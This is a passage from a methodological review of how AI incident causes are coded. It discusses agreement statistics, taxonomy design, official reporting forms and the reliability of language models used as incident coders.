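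The evidence behind the counts is also uneven. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, mostly those built around two popular frameworks. The other 53 came from anonymised reports by a few companies. The paper does not list the incidents, so outsiders cannot recode them. Two researchers reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so the figure does not measure how well they agreed when working alone.

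At least one of the causes given in the paper is doubtful. The paper attributes a 23 per cent loss of results to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and so failed a test for exact equality. In the number format that both languages normally use, those two values are identical, so the test could not have failed for that reason. Two coders who relied on this explanation could agree that the incident was a type error and both be wrong.

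The researchers could have tested the coders' accuracy as well as their agreement. To evaluate safeguards, they built a system of six components and introduced one fault for each of the 23 modes. They could have given coders the resulting logs without naming the fault and counted how often the coders found it.

### Why these causes seldom reach public databases

Most of these incidents would not qualify for a database of harms and near-harms, and journalists would rarely hear of them. Of the 156 incidents in the study by Ranganathan and colleagues, 150 affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses through which customers reach a model. In 75, the engineers only monitored the service, which was their response when a problem was temporary or corrected itself.

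Failures that make answers worse without stopping the service are more likely to hurt someone than crashes are, but harder to recognise. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, 51 per cent of incidents involved wrong or worse output while every routine check passed. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. If one did reach the news, the story would probably describe the bad answer but not the component that caused it.

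Companies' public notices often leave out the cause too. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could identify root causes from public reports of cloud incidents. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, prevented users from uploading files. The model attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". Root causes often take the form "A due to B", where A is what users noticed, and the models tended to repeat A and miss B. A person coding an incident from a news story has the same difficulty.

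The high kappas for engineers' records cannot be applied to news-based databases. Chen and colleagues' coders read explanations that engineers had already written, and the selection rules had excluded incidents without detailed explanations. The coders used a few broad categories derived from one company's incidents, and had practised together on those incidents. Access to good records did not ensure accurate coding, since the engineers had a 29 per cent error rate.

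Public evidence can support consistent coding if it is technical enough. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) coded 705 failures that users of open-source language models reported, using the full discussion of each problem. The coders practised on 50 cases and then reached agreement above 0.92 on symptom, root cause and lifecycle stage. Users of open models can inspect the software and post error messages, but victims of a faulty benefits system usually cannot.

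### What official forms ask about cause

Official reporting could bring some of the engineers' knowledge into the study of AI incidents, depending on what the forms cover. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for companies legally required to report. Sidhu and colleagues propose another form, meant to combine free text with categories.

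| Form | Main question about cause | Further detail | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | How is the AI system related to the incident? | Optional fields on training data, the model, interacting AI systems, wrongful use and steps to reproduce the incident | Several choices allowed, with room to explain |
| European Commission | What went wrong, and what is the likely cause? | Possible root causes in the final report | Free text |
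| Sidhu and colleagues | What factors are suspected? | Follow-up reports | Free text, plus boxes for data, model, system, deployment context, users, organisation, governance and external factors |

The OECD's mandatory question offers six kinds of link: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. None of the 29 criteria specifically covers faults in the AI system's own computing infrastructure or settings. If an engineer starts too few copies of a model during maintenance and the service fails, Chen and colleagues would code this as a configuration problem, but the OECD's definitions place an operator's incorrect configuration under human error. The OECD's coding draws attention to the engineer, although an automatic check on the settings might prevent the next outage more reliably.

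Anyone can fill in the OECD form, which includes a question about whether they work for the developer, use the system or were affected by it. Researchers could use the answer to judge roughly how confident to be, giving more weight to a technical cause reported by someone with access to the logs.

The Commission's form has no cause categories, so someone would have to code the text afterwards. It includes the software version, the date of detection and any corrective action, which news stories often omit. With version numbers, an investigator could connect failures in different countries to the same faulty update. Companies may also be more candid on a separate form for the most powerful general-purpose models because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, submitting that report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published this second form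 in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

The everyday failures recorded in Microsoft's tickets would not appear on either of the Commission's forms, because the duty to report covers only serious incidents. An outage would normally qualify only if it had grave consequences, such as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports also go to authorities, who do not have to publish them.

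If the authorities released anonymised reports, the pairs of early and final explanations might be the most useful part. By coding both, researchers could measure how often the final explanation matches the first. This would help them judge how far to trust first explanations in public databases, which are the only ones available for many incidents.

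## How fine can the categories be before coders stop agreeing?

Comparing early and final explanations would work only if coders gave the same explanation the same code, and they tend to do so less often as the categories get narrower. Codebook designers therefore have to choose between broad categories, which are of little use to an engineer, and narrow ones, whose counts may depend on who did the coding. Agreement statistics help with that choice, but they don't measure accuracy, because two coders can make the same mistake.

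### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of incidents to which two coders gave the same code. It is adequate when all the codes are about equally common, but misleading when one code dominates. Suppose two coders record the timing of 100 incidents, and each marks two as "pre-deployment", but not the same two. Both mark the other 96 "post-deployment", so their agreement is 96 per cent even though they did not agree that any incident was pre-deployment.

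Cohen's kappa, which suits two coders who give each incident one code, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if both coders had handed out the same numbers of codes at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The example resembles the MIT tracker's timing variable, where 98 per cent of the codes are "post-deployment", so a high percentage agreement on that variable would be almost no evidence that the coding is reliable. But kappa is unstable when a code is rare. In the example, kappa would have risen to 0.49 if the two coders had agreed on just one of their pre-deployment incidents.

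Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is the better choice when there are more than two coders, when different pairs code different incidents, or when the codes form a scale and small disagreements should count less than large ones. All three conditions held in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), where 16 volunteers in changing pairs rated reports about AI models on an ordered scale. The two raters in a pair gave identical ratings 85.4 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 96.2 per cent of the time. Alpha was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for the other.

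For multi-label coding, researchers often use the Jaccard index:

J = number of codes that both coders chose ÷ number of codes that at least one of them chose

If one coder enters "limited training data" and "distributional bias", and the other enters "distributional bias" and "underfitting", they share one of the three codes used between them, so J is 0.33. The index gives credit for partial agreement and ignores the many codes that neither coder chose, but it does not correct for chance.

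Small samples make all these estimates imprecise. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents. The kappa was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data could not rule out agreement by chance. Even a perfect score can be weak evidence. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 incidents into the same classes every time, for a kappa of 1.00. Two coders whose true rate of agreement was 86 per cent would match on all 20 about one time in 20.

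### What a finer code gains and loses

Suppose a codebook has two families of causes, data faults and software faults. Data faults divide into unrepresentative samples and wrong labels, and software faults into code bugs and wrong settings. Two coders each use the four subcodes equally often and agree on the subcode for 60 of 100 incidents. In 30 of the 40 disagreements, they choose the same family but different subcodes.

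| | Four subcodes | Two families |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Kappa | (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.47 | (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 |
| Information per code | 2 bits | 1 bit |

By the usual conventions, only the family codes are reliable enough to use. When the coders agree on the family, they also agree on the subcode in 60 of 90 cases, compared with the 45 expected by chance. Merging the subcodes halves the information per code, but most of what it removes is noise.

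Mutual information measures how much one coder's choice reveals about the other's. If the disagreements are spread evenly among the possible pairs of codes, it is 0.60 bits for the subcodes and 0.53 bits for the families. Moving from subcodes to families therefore removes one bit of information per code but lowers the mutual information by only 0.07 bits.

Merging codes does not always help. If 30 of the 40 disagreements had been between families, the coders would have agreed on the family in only 70 cases. Kappa for the families would have been 0.40, lower than for the subcodes. Codebook makers should find out which codes people confuse before deciding which to merge. Merging did help in HFACS, the aviation scheme, where coders agreed better on the four levels than on the 19 categories.

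### How well do incident coders agree?

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports one of the most detailed tests. Its taxonomy has 32 subcategories for how organisations respond to incidents, rather than what caused them. Two annotators separately labelled 300 records, giving each record up to five subcategories. Their agreement can be described in four very different ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
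| Agreement on 9,600 yes-or-no decisions (300 records × 32 subcategories) | 95% |
| Kappa, pooled over all subcategories | 0.76 |
| Jaccard index, pooled over all records (931 shared labels out of 1,417) | 0.66 |
| Records with identical sets of labels | 27% |

The 95 per cent is high mainly because most subcategories do not apply to most records. For counting how often a response occurs, the relevant figure is the kappa for that response. The 27 per cent matters more to someone who retrieves a single record and relies on all its labels.

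Agreement was lowest for "Conflict of Interest Protections". One annotator applied it to eight records and the other to three, with only one record in common. They agreed on 97 per cent of the records but kappa was only 0.17, the same pattern as in the pre-deployment example, this time in real data. The subcategory is so rare that the language model that produced the main results had used it for only six of 6,893 records.

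The annotators also had an easier task than most incident coders. They worked from lists of responses that a language model had already extracted from news articles, so they didn't have to find the relevant facts themselves.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) tested a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems. Two authors coded 16 incidents and revised the questions based on the difficulties they had. Three authors then applied the revised version to five incidents. Their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 per incident, with a mean of 0.71. The paper calls this good agreement, which is reasonable for open-ended tags, but the sample is small and the coders had helped write the taxonomy.

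Causes seem somewhat harder to code than harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports an alpha of 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, although that gap is small for a sample of 150 incidents.

### The appeal and cost of 29 groups

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) used much finer categories in *CORTEX*, a method for scoring the risks of AI systems. Its taxonomy has seven domains, 29 groups of vulnerabilities and more than 120 specific failure types. The researchers describe assigning each of over 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups by hand, but the counts they list add up to only 624.

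Going by those counts, a group code carries about 4.6 bits of information, compared with 2.6 bits for the seven domains and 0.14 bits for the MIT tracker's timing variable. Much of that advantage would disappear if coders could not agree on the groups, several of which overlap. "Training Bias – Demographic" (29 incidents) often causes "Discriminatory Outcomes" (57 incidents), and Amazon's hiring tool would fit both. An invented legal citation that a lawyer trusted could go under false outputs, misinformation or overreliance caused by hallucination.

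The number of groups also affects the risk scores. CORTEX bases a vulnerability group's likelihood on how its incident count ranks against those of the other groups. "UI-Induced Overtrust", in which a product's interface makes people trust it too much, has two incidents and ranks last. "Hallucination-Induced Overreliance" has 18. If the two were combined into one group for excessive trust, it would have 20 incidents and rank near the middle. An organisation that used these scores to set priorities could neglect a problem because the taxonomy had split it.

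### Why coders disagree

Some disagreement comes from thin reports. The AI Incident Database records public allegations without ruling on every factual claim, so one coder may code what a victim alleges while another codes only what the sources establish. Coders may also guess at missing details. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the reports on 112 of 1,331 incidents contained too little information to code the harm to an individual, and causes are usually less well documented than harms. If coders agree once they have a fuller account, such as an official investigation, the original reports caused the disagreement.

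Better evidence will not help coders choose between categories that overlap. The child-safety coders had particular trouble distinguishing a violation of contextual norms from a failure to comply with regulations. A company that offers a chatbot to young children without checking their ages may do both.

Other incidents have several causes, and coders may each correctly identify a different one. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* codes this as a robustness failure and mentions the lack of a human check before the armed response only as a contributing failure. Under the paper's rule, coders should choose the failure closest to the harm, which was arguably the missing check, since it came after the detector's mistake. If two coders choose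 different causes, a single-label scheme records a disagreement even if both would have accepted both codes.

Coders also differ in what they know and what they consider normal. In the test by Bieringer and colleagues, the largest disagreements were about harm, where two of the three coders had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which there is no established way to assess. Paeth and colleagues report that definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Such disagreement appears as a pattern across many incidents, as when one coder chooses "human error" far more often than everyone else.

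### Which remedies work?

Nested codes work well when incident reports give little detail. A coder who knows that the fault was in the data, but not whether the sample or the labels were wrong, can record the broader family and leave the subcode blank. Researchers can then measure agreement at each level and publish counts only for levels that are reliable enough. Nesting is less useful when coders confuse codes from different families.

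An "unknown" option stops coders from inventing an answer. CSET used such options widely in the second version of its harm taxonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which lists the instructions for each field, annotators would probably lack the information to describe a system's technical methods and should then enter "unclear". For some judgements about harm, they also had to explain why they had chosen "unclear". This requirement is sensible because coders may otherwise use the option to avoid difficult decisions. But agreement on "unknown" should not be counted as agreement on causes. If two coders mark the same 80 of 100 incidents as unknown and disagree on the other 20, their agreement is 80 per cent, even though they have not agreed on the cause of any incident.

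Decision rules are the natural way to handle overlapping categories, but they have to be consistent. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* has a rule that puts a regulator's fine under legal and regulatory actions and voluntary compensation under financial remedies. Yet one of its worked examples gives a regulator's $10 million fine both codes. If one coder followed the rule and another followed the example, their Jaccard index for that incident would be 0.5. The annotators in the test did not receive these rules, so the test did not measure how much the rules would have helped.

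Rules also need to specify how much evidence a code requires. CSET's annotators could record discrimination only if there was clear evidence of it, not because they expected it. They could, however, record a type of data input that no report mentioned if it had probably contributed to the harm. Each rule is reasonable for its field, but annotators who applied the wrong one would disagree for reasons unrelated to the incident.

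CSET broke difficult judgements into simpler questions. To judge whether harm was to be expected in a given setting, annotators first answered eight questions, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether its developers were testing it in controlled conditions. Paeth and colleagues found that these questions reduced variation between annotators. A cause scheme could do the same by asking whether the system had worked correctly on similar inputs before asking whether it had failed to generalise.

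Confidence modifiers let researchers check whether weak evidence is why coders disagree. In the GMF taxonomy, for example, they could calculate agreement separately for "known" and "potential" labels. If coders agreed well on known labels and badly on potential ones, the categories would probably be sound. GMF's text snippets would also show whether two coders had relied on different passages or read the same passage differently. With modifiers, though, researchers must also decide whether coders agree when one marks a label "known" and another marks the same label "potential".

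Testing any of these remedies requires double coding, in which two people code the same incident independently. CSET did this for every incident, followed by peer review and random quality checks, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. This takes a lot of labour, and CSET covered nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped annotating. Double coding a random sample takes less but may miss rare codes. In a sample of 150 incidents, a cause that accounts for 1 per cent of them would appear only once or twice. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* avoided this by deliberately including more records with rare labels, which is a good model for cause schemes.

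Disagreement also helps improve a codebook. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents from AIAAIC in nine rounds. Their software calculated alpha for each incident, and they used low values to find and revise unclear definitions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the group had yet tested the taxonomy.

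### Can categories be exclusive, exhaustive and informative?

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy can give every incident exactly one category without becoming too coarse to be informative. A single list of causes probably can't. Adding "other" makes the list exhaustive, but that code carries almost no information about the cause. A rule such as "choose the failure closest to the harm" makes the categories exclusive, but it forces coders to discard real causes.

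Separate fields are a better solution. In the Baltimore case, one field could record what the system got wrong and another which safeguard was missing. Each field would need only one answer, with "none" and "unknown" among the choices, and together they would describe the incident better than a single cause could. Abercrombie and colleagues instead allow several of their 69 specific harms to apply to one incident. Coders in effect answer 69 yes-or-no questions, mostly with "no", so kappa becomes unstable for the rare harms.

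More fields also mean more chances to disagree. If two coders agree 90 per cent of the time on each of five fields, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records for only 59 per cent of incidents (0.9⁵). That is acceptable for someone who analyses one field at a time, but a problem for anyone searching for a combination of causes, because an error in any field they search on can hide a match.

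### When the categories change

Even a reliable codebook goes out of date. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that a taxonomy of harms from new technology has to be flexible, unlike the naming of plants and animals, where stability is desirable. They expect to add specific harms more often than broad types. Nested codes therefore have another advantage, because researchers can keep comparing the broad types over time as the specific harms change.

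When a taxonomy gains a category, a count of zero for that category in older data is hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative took ten harm categories for its tracker from CSET and added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Data coded under the original ten categories could not show how common these three harms were, so their absence from that data is not evidence that they are new. Small changes to a taxonomy can go unnoticed. The AI Incident Database describes the MIT taxonomy of risk domains as having 23 specific categories, while Sidhu and colleagues count 24. A researcher who combines two sets of codes should first check that both use the same version of the taxonomy.

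A revision that only splits a category causes few problems, since an analyst can add the parts back together. Revisions cause more trouble when a new category takes incidents from more than one old one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* added "Incident Investigation" to an existing taxonomy, under which such investigations would have been split between incident response and testing and auditing. The new category became the most common label in all three databases. If someone had coded earlier incidents with the old taxonomy, both old categories would seem to decline after the revision, even if organisations had not changed their behaviour.

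Good documentation makes such breaks visible. CSET records how it adapted its general framework for the AI Incident Database, so that users can compare the result with other taxonomies built on the same framework. But to repair a break, somebody has to code a sample of incidents under both versions. Suppose coders find that 20 of 100 incidents previously labelled "hallucination" now belong under a new code for failed web searches. An analyst can then reduce the old hallucination counts by about a fifth before comparing them with the new ones. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 13 to 29 per cent, so a small difference between the adjusted old counts and the new ones would not be evidence that hallucinations had become more or less common.

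## Can language models do the coding reliably?

People take a long time to recode incidents whenever a taxonomy changes. CSET's annotators covered nearly 300 incidents in two years, whereas the MIT AI Incident Tracker has used a language model to code 1,600 and can recode them all under a new codebook. But nobody reads most of the results, so the case for trusting them depends on the few incidents that people have also coded.

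### How the MIT tracker codes an incident

Mylius, who developed the tool, describes a process that sends two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic:

1. A program collects the text of the reports that the AI Incident Database holds on the incident.
2. In the first request, the model summarises the incident, lists the harms by category, and assigns codes for entity, intent, timing and type of risk.
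3. In the second request, the model rates the severity of each listed harm. It receives the list of harms but not the articles, because commentary in the articles had contributed to wrong ratings.
4. The program stores the codes with a short reason for each. It also stores a confidence rating, based on whether the reports contained enough information.

The second request keeps a journalist's opinions from affecting the severity ratings, but the model assigns the cause codes in the first request, when it still has the whole article. If most headlines about a crash blame the driver, that emphasis can affect the entity code.

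The stored reasons help reviewers find mistakes, and in most of the misclassifications Mylius examined, the reason revealed the flaw. A convincing reason is still weak evidence that the code is right, since the same model generated both. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that for about 20 per cent of incidents, the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points. He gives no similar figure for the cause codes.

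In a June update, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) added a diagram of potential causes for each incident, and fields for ambiguities and alternative interpretations. Reviewers can use these fields to find the incidents most worth rereading. The AI Incident Database labels the MIT codes on its pages "Machine-Classified", so readers can distinguish them from codes that people assigned.

### Two experts and eight models

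The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot test of the tracker in June 2026. The test used 10 incidents, one from each of the seven broad types of risk and a second from each of the three most common types. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded the incidents separately, using the same criteria as the models and only the evidence in the reports. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of codes. The team compared eight models' codes with this agreed set and used the reviewers' initial agreement as the baseline.

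| Taxonomy | Ratings | Models' results with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several models reached or exceeded the baseline |
| Causal (entity, intent and timing) | 30 | Every model comfortably exceeded the baseline |
| Type of risk, 7 domains | 10 | Most models were close to the baseline |
| Type of risk, 24 subdomains | 10 | Some models fell about one incident short |
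| Risk level under the EU's AI Act | 10 | Four of the eight models did worse than chance |

The reviewers' agreement on severity set a low baseline. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31 ("fair" by the usual convention), so a model could exceed it and still rate severity badly. For the EU risk level, the reviewers reached 0.56 ("moderate").

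The team then tried to improve the instructions for the EU risk level. It asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of the eight models, to read the models' reasons for their ratings, especially for ratings that differed from the agreed codes, and propose five clarifications. The team tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the baseline on all five taxonomies.

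### How much can 10 incidents show?

The causal taxonomy gave the best results, but its score combines entity, intent and timing. As 98 per cent of the tracker's incidents are post-deployment, a random sample of 10 would contain no pre-deployment incidents about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). A program that always coded timing as post-deployment would then get all 10 timing codes right. Even if it matched only 6 of 10 codes on entity and 6 of 10 on intent, its combined score would be 22 out of 30, or 73 per cent. The easy timing codes also raise the reviewers' baseline, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but separate scores for entity and intent would be far more informative.

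Another problem with the baseline affects all five taxonomies. The team compared each reviewer's codes with those of one other person, but compared the models' codes with ones that two people had discussed. Suppose that each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they never give the same wrong answer. They will agree on 64 per cent of incidents (0.8 × 0.8). If discussion always leads them to the right code, a model that is right only 64 per cent of the time will match the human baseline, despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

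Ten incidents are also too few to rank the models. If a model matches the agreed code on 8 of 10, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The MIT team therefore treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The 100 severity ratings come from the same 10 incidents, so they contain less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would.

The result with the revised instructions is weaker evidence still, because the team developed and tested the revisions on the same incidents. Suppose six versions of the instructions each had a true accuracy of 70 per cent. If their scores varied independently, the highest score would average about 87 per cent on 10 incidents. The team also based its clarifications on the same disagreements that the test then counted. The team plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for future checks. These problems do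 not affect the result for the causal taxonomy, because the models passed with the original instructions.

The pilot also measured self-consistency, or how often a model gave the same rating across three runs on the same incident. Opus 4.6 averaged 94 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent, even though Haiku was among the three models that most clearly beat the severity baseline. Rerunning an inconsistent model on the same data can change a trend. High consistency does not guarantee accuracy, though, because a model may repeat the same mistake in every run.

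The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pages on the tracker present this evidence differently. The page with the yearly chart describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. The main page, *How is AI harming us?*, still says that "a systematic validation study has not yet been completed". The main page is the better guide to how far to trust the codes, because a pilot of 10 incidents is not a systematic validation.

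### Comparing a model with one person at a time

Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as one more rater and comparing it with each human rater separately. They were testing a tool for searching incident databases, which asks the model whether an incident matches a question about a particular group and harm, such as injuries involving autonomous vehicles.

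| Test | Task | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues, ChatGPT | Describing AI security incidents | About 0.55 | 0.71 (Jaccard index) |
| Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Coding what people did after an incident | 87% | 93% |
| | Coding who did it | 79% | 90% |
| Mengesha and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Matching incidents to a question on autonomous vehicles | 0.69 | 0.56 (Cohen's kappa) |
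| | Matching incidents to a question on chatbots | 0.81 | 0.68 (Cohen's kappa) |

The figures in different rows can't be compared because the tasks and measures differ. The ChatGPT result is mainly of historical interest. Bieringer and colleagues concluded from it that language models should only support human annotators. *FAIL* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to find and classify software failures in articles from 11 news sources. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 incidents before using it on the AIAAIC repository, and found it somewhat less reliable than the study's human coders.

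The newer kappas look better overall, but on autonomous vehicles the model agreed with people much less about whether the harm in question had occurred (0.51, against 0.80 between people) than about whether the right group was involved (0.77, against 0.67). On chatbots, one of the four comparisons between the model and a person was a perfect 1.00, and the researchers suspect that the person may have seen the model's answers. Without that comparison, the model's average would fall from 0.81 to about 0.75. Only three or four people rated each topic, and the researchers ran one model once, so they call the test a sanity check.

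None of these tests required the model to infer a technical cause. Matching a report to "an injury involving an autonomous vehicle" mostly depends on facts a journalist would include. To choose between limited training data and a badly set threshold as the cause, the model would usually need facts the journalist doesn't have.

### When three models vote

Having several models vote can help guard against a single model's mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used this approach for a list of security risks drawn up by OWASP, a community of software security specialists. Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 separately assigned each of 6,639 incidents to one of 20 categories or marked it as out of scope. The study recorded whether all three models agreed, only two did, or none did.

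A majority vote among models is more useful when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time, and the models will be unanimous in every error. Models trained on similar text are likely to share some errors, especially when a report omits the cause and one explanation is much more familiar than the others.

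The study measured precision, the share of incidents assigned to a category that belong there. Precision ranged from 93 per cent for two categories, including prompt injection (hiding or inserting instructions that make a model misbehave), to 13 per cent for weaknesses in the numerical representations that systems use to search text. The models often confused those weaknesses with poisoned data. They also had difficulty separating the exposure of a system's hidden instructions from prompt injection, because attackers often expose the instructions to prepare a better injection. This second confusion is a problem with single-label coding as much as with the models, since both codes would be correct.

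To measure precision, people checked 323 classifications by hand, all from technical security databases. The study did not measure precision for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which are based on news summaries like those most coders of AI incidents must use. In a separate check, the classifications reproduced only 26 per cent of the labels in a set of 46 agent incidents that OWASP had curated independently.

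The human answer key was not independent of the models. One of the study's authors labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes before choosing final labels. The first label differed from the models' consensus 75 per cent of the time, or in about 900 incidents, but the final label differed in only 553. The author therefore switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 incidents or more. The models' answers may have reflected details the author had missed, or the author may have deferred to them. Labels from a second person who never saw the votes could have helped to separate these explanations.

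The study also tested whether classifiers recognised the roughly 38 per cent of its 1,200 incidents that fitted none of the categories. Its baseline classifier put them all in categories, and even a stronger model recognised only 49 per cent of them. The same tendency may help to explain why the MIT tracker so rarely uses "other".

### Sorting the news and grouping failures

According to the OECD, its monitor first uses GPT-4o mini to remove news events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. GPT-4o then classifies each remaining event from a summary. The process repeats for each article about the event, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. This guards against a misleading summary, but several outlets may have printed the same agency story, in which case the labels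 for their articles are not independent.

Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and fill in fields such as harm type and severity. It also checks whether any of the ten most similar existing summaries describe the same event as the new one. The OECD's account of the method gives no error rates for these steps. The OECD does note that the summary and other fields date from when the entry was added, so they would not automatically change if investigators established a cause later.

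The OECD's monitor publishes a machine-generated reason for each label. According to the reason given in its entry on a health authority's warning about mushroom-identification apps, the apps compare appearances but cannot detect toxins. The monitor labels the event a hazard because a user could die but nobody had reported a poisoning. The reason includes a useful description of the failure mechanism, but the monitor has no field for causes, so a researcher would have to extract such descriptions from thousands of entries.

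Models can also help group related reports or failures. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for linking new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database, which would save editors time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives failure modes from 5,001 sessions in which people used coding agents. An earlier model's scores marked 1,033 of these sessions as possible failures. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for concrete failures in the 1,033 and described what had gone wrong. The researchers then converted the descriptions into embeddings and grouped similar ones, which produced 538 failure modes.

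This method can find failures that nobody thought to put in a codebook. But the groups average fewer than two sessions each, which is too few for most comparisons. The grouping also depends on how the model described each failure. If the descriptions mention only that an agent deleted a file, a deletion caused by a misunderstood instruction could end up in the same group as one caused by a faulty tool.

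The same paper uses a method for correcting imperfect labels that would suit incident databases better. People check a random sample, and researchers use the errors in it to adjust the model's overall count. In its simplest form,

corrected share = model's share in all incidents + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model codes 30 per cent of 1,600 incidents as data faults. In a random sample of 200, it codes 32 per cent that way, but people code only 22 per cent. The model overcounts by 10 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the incidents is 30 − 10, or 20 per cent. In experiments, Li and colleagues used a version of this correction to reduce the number of reliable labels they needed from 3,045 to 896, though they had to examine nearly three times as many sessions. The correction improves the total but doesn't identify which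 individual codes are wrong. The corrected total is also only as accurate as the people who checked the sample.

### Agreement on the wrong cause

People and models can agree on a code and both be wrong, because they read the same incomplete story. If a newspaper reports that a face-recognition system failed on a dark-skinned man, a person and three models may all choose biased training data as the cause, even if the real cause was a badly set matching threshold. Adding more models would make the wrong code seem better supported.

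Errors can also enter before the coding starts. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the model agreed with each of the two annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. But all three worked from the same machine-extracted lists. If the extraction had left out an item or added a false one, all three could have agreed because of the same error.

Language models readily supply causes that a report never states. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident View* includes "a list of possible causes identified by the model" for each incident. Such a list can give an investigator ideas to test, but counting its entries as findings would be misleading. For instance, a model could easily suggest several causes for the Toyooka bus incident, although the city's notice gave none. A tracker could reduce this risk by requiring a quotation from a report for every cause it records as known,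 as GMF does with its text snippets. A program could then check that the quotation appears in the report. This would catch invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the code.

### A test against investigated causes

To measure accuracy, researchers need incidents whose causes somebody later established with access to the evidence. Crash investigations, court findings and detailed company post-mortems could supply them. A convincing test would work as follows:

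1. Researchers choose the cases by a fixed rule, such as every investigation that certain agencies completed in a given period, so that they do not pick only famous or simple ones.
2. They collect the news reports from the first two weeks after each incident and remove anything published later.
3. Two experts who have not seen the early reports independently turn the investigators' findings into codes. They allow several causes where the findings support them.
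4. Other people and several models code the early reports separately, with "unknown" as an option and a confidence modifier for each cause. The researchers settle the models' instructions beforehand on different incidents.
5. The same coders and models then code the full investigation reports.

In the last step, if a model did badly on the early news reports but well on the investigations, those reports would have lacked the necessary evidence. If it did badly on both, the problem would be in the model or the codebook. The researchers should also score wrong causes separately from answers of "unknown", since a model that guesses every time may find more true causes than a cautious person while adding many false ones.

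The Tempe crash is well documented, but it would be a poor choice for this test because a model was probably trained on the NTSB's findings and could repeat them without inferring anything from the early news. The researchers should therefore use investigations published after the models' training ended, or at least prompt each model about the incident without any articles to check what it can reproduce from training.

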